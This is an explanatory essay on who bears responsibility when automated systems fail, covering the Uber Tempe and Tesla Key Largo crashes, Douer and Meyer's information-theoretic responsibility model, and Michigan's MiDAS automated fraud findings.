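Changing how manufacturers justify their assumptions has been harder. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to act on cases where Boeing and other manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly. The FAA was to make them consider every alarm that could accompany the failure. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, and it wanted cockpit systems that indicate which action is most urgent. In 2002 a joint FAA and industry study had found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with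 a particular design.

Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act directs the FAA to require manufacturers to assess the safety of significant design changes using realistic pilot response times, and to submit the assumptions behind those assessments. In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety, mainly to deal with hidden failures that become dangerous when something else goes wrong. The rule doesn't specify how often a crew may fail to respond, so a manufacturer that relies on pilots still needs its own evidence that they can do what it expects.

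## The Tempe and Key Largo car crashes: who was held responsible

The 737 MAX pilots were trying to correct the automation when they lost control, but in two fatal car crashes, in Tempe, Arizona (2018) and Key Largo, Florida (2019), the person supervising the car was not looking at the road. Arizona prosecutors charged the supervisor but not the company that ran the car. In Florida, a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but still ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million.

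### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was driving itself along a mapped route at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

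| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
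| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
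| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. It used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane, so for four seconds it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators that they often met people doing so.

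The car failed to brake partly by design. Uber worried that false alarms would make it brake violently and unnecessarily, so if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

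*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That is a good objection to the alert, which left her a fifth of a second to respond. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

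Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, one glance lasted 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such use.

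### What Uber had decided

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might be worse.

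Uber had also halved the crew in each car. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while a second recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague beside her who might have objected to her watching a television show.

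A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. With so few checks, nobody can tell how common phone use was, but Uber knew it involved more than one or two people. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

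After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on. These changes suggest that Uber could have made its testing safer before the crash, though it also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which makes false alarms easier to tolerate.

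### The operator's conviction

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and found that methamphetamine had probably impaired her. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal fault.

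Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision about whom to charge to the attorney of a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. The analysis mattered because the crash video made the road look darker than it was.

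Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon after the crash. Because of the settlement, no jury would divide the fault between Vasquez and Uber in a lawsuit by the family.

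### The Key Largo crash

Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver-assistance features, keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing off the road.

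McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph but was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and took the car to 62 mph. He said the car gave him no warning before the crash (CleanTechnica, 2025). The two sides disagreed about what the rest of the system should have done after the override.

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed some of their claims but let the main ones go to trial. That August the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jurors chose these percentages using their own judgement, although researchers have proposed formal measures of a person's share of responsibility.

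### Was Autopilot defective?

The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, which would have made it unavailable where McGee crashed. They said the car should also have had a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. They argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the car could do. Their lead lawyer told the jury that the name showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people and take big risks with their lives, according to Michigan Public (2025).

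Tesla blamed McGee. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It says that Tesla gave drivers extensive warnings and that everyone knows it is dangerous to search for a phone while driving. Braking for objects outside the lane might also make a car stop for hazards that are not there and be hit from behind. Uber had given much the same reason for its one-second delay.

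Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. The Chamber's point that few cars had these features in 2019 answers the first test better than the second. Camera monitoring was not yet standard when Tesla built McGee's car, but the NTSB had already pointed out the risk in 2017, when it asked six manufacturers of cars with this kind of partial automation to find better ways of detecting when a driver had stopped paying attention.

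It is harder to tell whether better design would have changed what McGee did. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might still have dropped his phone and reached for it. But if he bent down because he trusted the car to stop, Autopilot helped cause the crash even though his foot was on the accelerator. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash, and blames Tesla's marketing for this belief. The jury accepted at least part of this argument. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, it found that Tesla's technology had helped enable McGee to take his eyes off the road and had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

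### The damages and the appeal

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed its 33% share, about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) explains that McGee owed nothing under the verdict because he was not a defendant. Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

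Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own share, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million and its total bill to about $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million, which would set the limit at $387 million and leave the jury's award unchanged.

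Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, partly because it thought references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

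In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury held McGee mainly responsible. But McGee's share of the fault does not settle whether Tesla deserved punishment, because a company can behave badly even when someone else contributed more to a crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by late 2026.

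### How the two supervisors' situations differed

| | Tempe | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A paid operator watched an experimental system that did all the driving. | An owner used driver assistance while pressing the accelerator himself. |
| Training | Uber gave operators about three weeks, including practice with dummies that imitated pedestrians. | Tesla relied on warnings to the driver. |
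| Monitoring | A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched. | The car could warn an inattentive driver but had no camera-based monitoring. |
| Marketing | Uber was not selling the car to its operator, and taught her its limitations. | Tesla sold the system under the name "Autopilot". |

Vasquez and McGee both held the position that Baum and Laux call a switch, since each car kept going unless they intervened. McGee was also controlling his car's speed, so he contributed more directly to his crash than Vasquez did to hers.

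Uber had trained Vasquez to expect the car to fail, so marketing cannot explain why she trusted it, but 73 trips may have made her complacent. McGee had the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's public claims to encourage his trust. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that a judge in a California case over a later crash found the name itself misleading and allowed a fraud claim to continue. Tesla settled that case in September 2026, before a jury could hear it.

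Neither Vasquez's training nor Tesla's warnings to McGee kept the driver's eyes on the road. A camera-based alarm that reacted within seconds might have helped in both cars. In Tempe, it could have alerted Vasquez many times, since she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. McGee had only just dropped his phone, so an alarm might have reached him too late.

### The moral crumple zone

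A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can play a similar role for an automated system. When the system fails, people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over it, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, before both crashes, so she did not devise the idea to explain them.

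An Observer column, Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term "moral crumple zone" to Vasquez, as well as to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner. The comparison fits the legal outcome in Tempe. Vasquez was the only one to face criminal charges, though she had no control over Uber's decisions to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, delay its own, remove the second operator and leave the recordings mostly unwatched.

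It fits Vasquez's conduct less well. She had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, and she knew that Uber banned phones. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had the power to intervene and understood the job, but lacked the self-control to do it. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is persuasive for an operator whose attention drifts after an hour of uneventful driving, but Vasquez had put her phone in the console before the car left the garage, and the show was already streaming when it reached the public road. Complacency may explain why she thought this was safe, but she still chose to do it.

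Vasquez and Uber can both be at fault, because either could probably have prevented the death. An attentive operator would likely have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly, and so would Volvo's braking system. The prosecution wronged Vasquez only if it treated her as solely responsible or punished her more than her part deserved. Probation for endangerment is a fairly light sentence for a death, which weakens the second complaint. Uber also faced some consequences, since it paid a settlement and stopped testing in Arizona.

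In the Key Largo case, blaming the driver, McGee, mostly failed to protect Tesla. The jury gave him the larger share of the fault, which is easy to defend given his speed and the phone, but it also examined Tesla's design and marketing separately. The plaintiffs also had crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist. An independent researcher recovered it, and the judge later sanctioned Tesla for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. Without data like this, a court may have little to judge except the driver's conduct.

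The case was also unusual because the person who died was a bystander. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers themselves. In most states, an injured driver who is 67% at fault recovers nothing from the manufacturer. If that driver's losses were $10 million, the manufacturer would avoid paying its 33% share of $3.3 million.

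## Measuring the human's share of responsibility

The Key Largo jury used its judgement to put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose calculating a person's share from how much uncertainty about an outcome remains once we know everything the machine did. The share is 0 if no uncertainty remains, because the machine then determined the outcome, and 1 if knowing what the machine did doesn't help predict the outcome.

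### Entropy and the formula

Douer and Meyer measure uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If X can turn out in several ways, each with a probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, because the result is easier to predict. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

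The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after we learn Y. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action that the person and machine finally take, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. In the simplest case, the machine gives one piece of advice, Y, and the person makes the final decision, X. The formula then becomes

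Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the advice and the decision taken together.

For example, a customs program might mark parcels "search" or "release" equally often, with an officer making the final decision. She departs from its advice in 5% of cases, equally often in either direction. Her decisions therefore also split evenly, and H(X) is 1. Given the advice, there is a 5% chance that she did the opposite, so H(X | Y) is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29. Her share is also 0.29. If she departs from the advice in 20% of cases, her share rises to 0.72.

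These shares are much larger than the fraction of decisions she changes, because the formula measures how hard her decisions are to predict from the advice.

### Departures that don't help

An officer can be unpredictable without being useful. Suppose the program is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 parcels, and its errors are split equally between "search" and "release".

| Officer | Departures per 1,000 parcels | Share | Wrong decisions |
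|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Departs only when the program is wrong | 100 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Departs at random, one time in five | 200 | 0.72 | 260 |
| Always does the opposite | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |

The officer who departs from the advice at random corrects 20 errors and spoils 180 good decisions, yet her measured share of responsibility is larger than that of the officer who makes no mistakes. The officer who always does the opposite of the advice causes the most harm, but her share is 0 because her decisions can be predicted perfectly from the advice.

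Douer and Meyer largely avoid this problem in their predictions by assuming a rational person who knows how good the machine is and departs from its advice only when her own evidence justifies it. But when researchers calculate a share from what people actually did, the figure doesn't distinguish insight from random variation.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a measure that counts only information that could improve a decision. In a test on spotting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value, and people's unaided decisions provided about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only 30%, so they lost more than half of the value in those predictions.

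### When the model predicts a small share

Douer and Meyer first applied the model to a weapon that identifies targets automatically while a person decides whether to fire. The person's share of responsibility depended mainly on how well the person and the machine could each tell targets from other objects. When the machine's ability was more than double the person's, the person's share fell below 20%, and when it was triple, the share was close to 0.

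The human's share of responsibility rose further if the weapon's designers and its operator disagreed about which errors were worse. An operator who fears hitting civilians more than the designers did has reason to distrust the weapon's advice, even if the weapon recognises targets better than she does.

The calculation gave the same result whether the operator had to authorise each attack (a gate) or could only abort it (a switch), because it ignored time. Baum and Laux treat this difference as fundamental. In a real attack, an operator who hesitates for ten seconds prevents the shot if it needs authorisation, but permits it if it goes ahead unless aborted.

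### What happened when people used the machines

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students, who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so the students could not be certain which items were defective. A red or green light showed a machine's separate classification of each item.

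The researchers made the heights overlap more for half the students, who could classify about 69% of items correctly without help, compared with about 87% for the others. Every student judged 100 items with a machine that was 69% accurate and 100 with one that was 87% accurate, and the researchers analysed the last 50 of each. The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Student's own rating |
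|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students contributed less when the machine was better, as the model predicted. But with the stronger machine, the weaker students contributed nearly four times their predicted share. They overestimated their own ability, and their larger share made the inspection less accurate than the machine alone. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

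A further experiment with 30 weaker students found almost the same gap, with a measured share of responsibility of 43% against a predicted 12%. It also included a machine that was equally good at telling the items apart but showed red much more readily. This machine caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the sound ones. The model predicted that students would rely on it less and have a 73% share, and their measured share was 85%.

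Across the two experiments, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This supports using the model to rank designs by how much responsibility they leave to the person. It is weaker support for any particular percentage, since the correlation can be high even when the model predicts 12% and the measured share is 46%.

The students' ratings rose and fell with their measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their contribution quite accurately. The ratings show that students knew which machine left them more to do, but not whether a student knew that her share was 46% rather than 12%. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed.

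### How observers judged the same work

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) repeated the task with 30 pairs of students, all in the weaker condition. In each pair, one student did the task while the other watched from behind. With the stronger machine, the workers' share of responsibility was 49%, again far above the predicted 12%. Their average response rates imply that they got about 19 of every 100 items wrong, compared with 13 for the machine alone.

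When the machine improved, the workers' ratings of their own responsibility fell from 4.5 to 2.5, but observers' ratings of the workers' responsibility fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers noticed that the machine was doing more but did not adjust their ratings enough. Douer and Meyer warn that a manager could make the same mistake and blame an employee who was right to trust the machine.

Other studies of outsiders' judgements fit this pattern. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. Average ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's part grew. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people saw a human as more of a cause than an AI even when both had done the same thing.

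The students in the inspection experiments learned after every item whether they had been right. A customs officer may never find out what was in the parcels she released, so her sense of her own contribution could be less accurate than theirs.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Douer and Meyer's formula measures causal responsibility, which is how much a person's actions contributed to an outcome. Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves praise or blame, and legal responsibility concerns whether a court can punish her or make her pay. Both also depend on the duties she had accepted.

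The Tempe crash shows why a small causal share is not an excuse. Under the formula, an operator who never touches the controls has a share of 0, whether she is watching the road or a television show. If she should have intervened, her share is small because she neglected her duty. Conversely, a doctor who prescribes a drug without any advice from a machine has the whole causal share, but she does not deserve blame if the patient has an allergy that nobody could have known about.

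A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court traditionally awards full damages if it finds that the defendant more probably than not caused the harm, so a defendant who was 51% likely to have caused it would pay everything, and one who was 49% likely would pay nothing. Comparative responsibility, the approach in the Key Largo case, instead divides the damages between the parties.

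A calculated share of responsibility, such as 12%, is an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that this average cannot be used to judge a single event. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned, but whether he should have done so depends partly on how often such warnings are false.

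For a single event, they propose two calculations. One compares the person's estimate of the situation with the estimates she would have reached from her own information alone and from the machine's alone. The closer hers is to the machine's, the smaller her share. The other measures how reasonable her action was:

Reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

U is the net benefit a person could expect from an action, given what they knew at the time. Someone who took the best available action by this measure scores 1, even if it ended in disaster. This score is closer than a causal share to what is needed in a disciplinary hearing. But it depends on the units used for U. An action one unit worse than the best scores 0.37. If an investigator measures the same gap as ten smaller units, the action scores less than 0.0001.

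### Help that removes the choice

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it and understood the situation well enough. Decision support can reduce both her contribution and her understanding while making the system safer. *Don't blame me* describes a drone experiment in which 274 people each handled ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving a participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

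Participants with one available action chose correctly more often than the others but felt less responsible. Those with two felt as responsible as those with six but were not significantly more accurate. *Don't blame me* concludes that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. That may be true, but in this experiment removing options made the drone safer only when participants had one action left.

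The participants reported how responsible they felt, which is different from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet people who could choose between useless actions felt more responsible than people who could not. A designer could therefore give overseers a strong sense of responsibility without giving them any power to prevent harm. The paper's abstract also reports no difference between the groups in how they judged the AI, but its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

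### Does explaining a decision make it harder to assign responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility. When a person makes a single choice at the end, it is easy to identify what she did but hard to see how the program reached the options it gave her. They favour repeated questions, which reveal more of this process but make it harder to tell which answer or calculation caused a bad result.

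If the customs program asks the officer 20 yes-or-no questions about a parcel and then releases it, and the parcel contains drugs, the record of questions and answers explains a lot about the decision. But her fourth answer may have mattered only because of her eleventh, and the program made its own calculations in between.

However, the same record of intermediate steps can help to assign responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues model the program as deterministic, so the same answers always produce the same result. An investigator could therefore change one answer, rerun the program and see whether it would have stopped the parcel. Testing every answer would take only 20 reruns. The investigator could not do this without the record.

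*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a simpler system, in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If the AI makes an error that a person deciding alone would have avoided, the paper attributes responsibility to the AI and whoever designed the handover.

Reruns would not always work. Changing an answer might lead to a question the officer never had to answer. If two wrong answers were each enough to release the parcel, correcting only one would not change the outcome. Testing every combination of 20 answers would take more than a million reruns, and many AI systems do not give the same output every time. The trade-off therefore exists for long or unpredictable exchanges, but calling it "unavoidable" is too strong for short ones with good records.

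Even a successful rerun establishes only causal responsibility. If the decisive answer was wrong because the program's question was ambiguous, much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the question. Qi and colleagues also assign responsibility to the person when the AI passes her a case and she gets it wrong, as she would have without the AI. That rule makes her a moral crumple zone if nobody could have got the case right.

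Courts can sometimes divide liability without knowing the exact cause. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who had developed a deadly cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure. A court could try to divide liability between the officer and the program's maker in a similar way, but it would need a measure to use in place of exposure. If it used Douer and Meyer's measure of the human's share, an officer who had approved every recommendation without looking would owe nothing.

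## Michigan's automated fraud findings and human review in government

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find benefit fraud, impose penalties and collect the money. The program settled many cases without any decision by an employee. In others, an employee investigated or made the finding. The state later reviewed both kinds of cases and reversed most of the fully automated findings and nearly half of those involving an employee.

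### One claimant's case

Kristen Mendyk received unemployment benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. In 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan allowed a lawsuit over MiDAS to continue. Its ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes what happened to Mendyk after her benefits ended.

1. **The flag.** MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. In Mendyk's case an employer had challenged her claim, and an employee opened three fraud cases.
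2. **The questionnaire.** In November 2013 the agency posted a fraud questionnaire to an address she had left. She accepted that it was her job to keep her address up to date.
3. **The missed reply.** Claimants had 14 days to answer by post, or 10 if they had chosen online contact. The agency's "logic trees", the fixed rules it had given the program, treated silence as intentional fraud.
4. **The finding.** MiDAS recorded three findings of fraud, completing the last stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The notices went to her old address, the first of them on the same day as the questionnaire. (She had also left one from 2012 unanswered.)
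5. **The collection.** In February 2014 the agency billed her $32,748, made up of $9,355 in overpaid benefits and the rest in penalties and interest. From May 2014 it took her tax refunds and part of her wages, $5,983.71 in all.

Mendyk conceded misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. MiDAS could not distinguish a mistake from a lie. In 2017, while bankrupt, she signed a court settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, so her case is stronger evidence that the procedure was bad than that she was innocent.

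Grant Bauserman and his former employer both answered the agency's questions, and both said he had not worked there while receiving benefits. The agency still found that he had committed fraud and demanded $19,910, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019). The agency took his tax refunds in June 2015 and withdrew the finding that September, three weeks after he sued.

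The questionnaire gave claimants little chance to defend themselves. In it, the agency asked whether they had intentionally given false information. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the agency did not tell them why it suspected them. Some multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant wrote that she had not meant to mislead anyone.

Some of the suspicions arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency often spread the total evenly over the 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would give her $500 in every week, and she would appear to have hidden eight weeks of wages. Another claimant in the federal case, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

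### What the employees did

Employees could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees. Because they had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, they could not consider intent any better than the program could. In the case of a third claimant, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside almost every step. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived. She called in December 2014 with a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. The agency issued another finding of fraud in January 2015, and she won her appeal in May 2017.

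CSG, a consultant to the agency, had instead recommended that MiDAS suggest a decision and an examiner make it, but an examiner who disagreed with the program would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". The design the agency rejected would therefore have involved an examiner in each case but made it harder for her to clear a claimant than to accuse one.

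The agency also collected a lot of money from its findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### The 93% and the 44%

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones in batches. It published figures during the review, and people often quote figures from different batches together.

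| Stage of the review | Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016, partial | Computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, partial | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The first count comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In May of that year, the Associated Press (2017) compared interim figures of 93% and 44%. The proper comparison is between 85% and 44%, the figures the agency gave in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination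 cases* (2017).

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and said it would refund $20.8 million. It had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The cases from those two years involved 49,910 people, some with more than one case. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency has since put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

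Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The distinction mattered to claimants because the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment.

### What the gap can and cannot show

Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so their involvement may not fully explain why the error rate in their cases was about half that in the others. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency said that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, so these claimants were probably more likely to have explained themselves. The two groups may also have contained different proportions of real fraud from the start.

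The difference in reversal rates could have arisen even if the investigators had confirmed every case without reading it. If 15% of the claimants in the computer-only group and 56% of those in the other group had committed fraud, an accurate review would still have reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the first group and 44% in the second.

The gap could also understate the investigators' contribution. The state reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so the figures omit claimants whom investigators had cleared at the time. To measure the benefit of investigation, the agency would have had to send a random half of its flagged cases to investigators and then count the wrong decisions in each half, including cases where investigators cleared someone who had committed fraud.

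Even so, a 44% reversal rate is unacceptable for accusations of fraud. The state withdrew about 9,900 findings that an investigator had supposedly dealt with. The agency's reasons for its first 6,872 reversals in the staff-involved cases suggest what went wrong. In 72% of them, it had averaged the claimant's wages over the quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Some of these claimants may really have worked while receiving benefits, because the agency reversed such findings whenever the employer didn't supply weekly figures, which was often.

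In another 15% of the reversals, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the decision. Investigators might have prevented many of these errors if they had had more time or been told to telephone claimants before accusing them. They could not have prevented most of the errors from averaging, because averaging was agency policy and their job was to apply it.

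### The settlements

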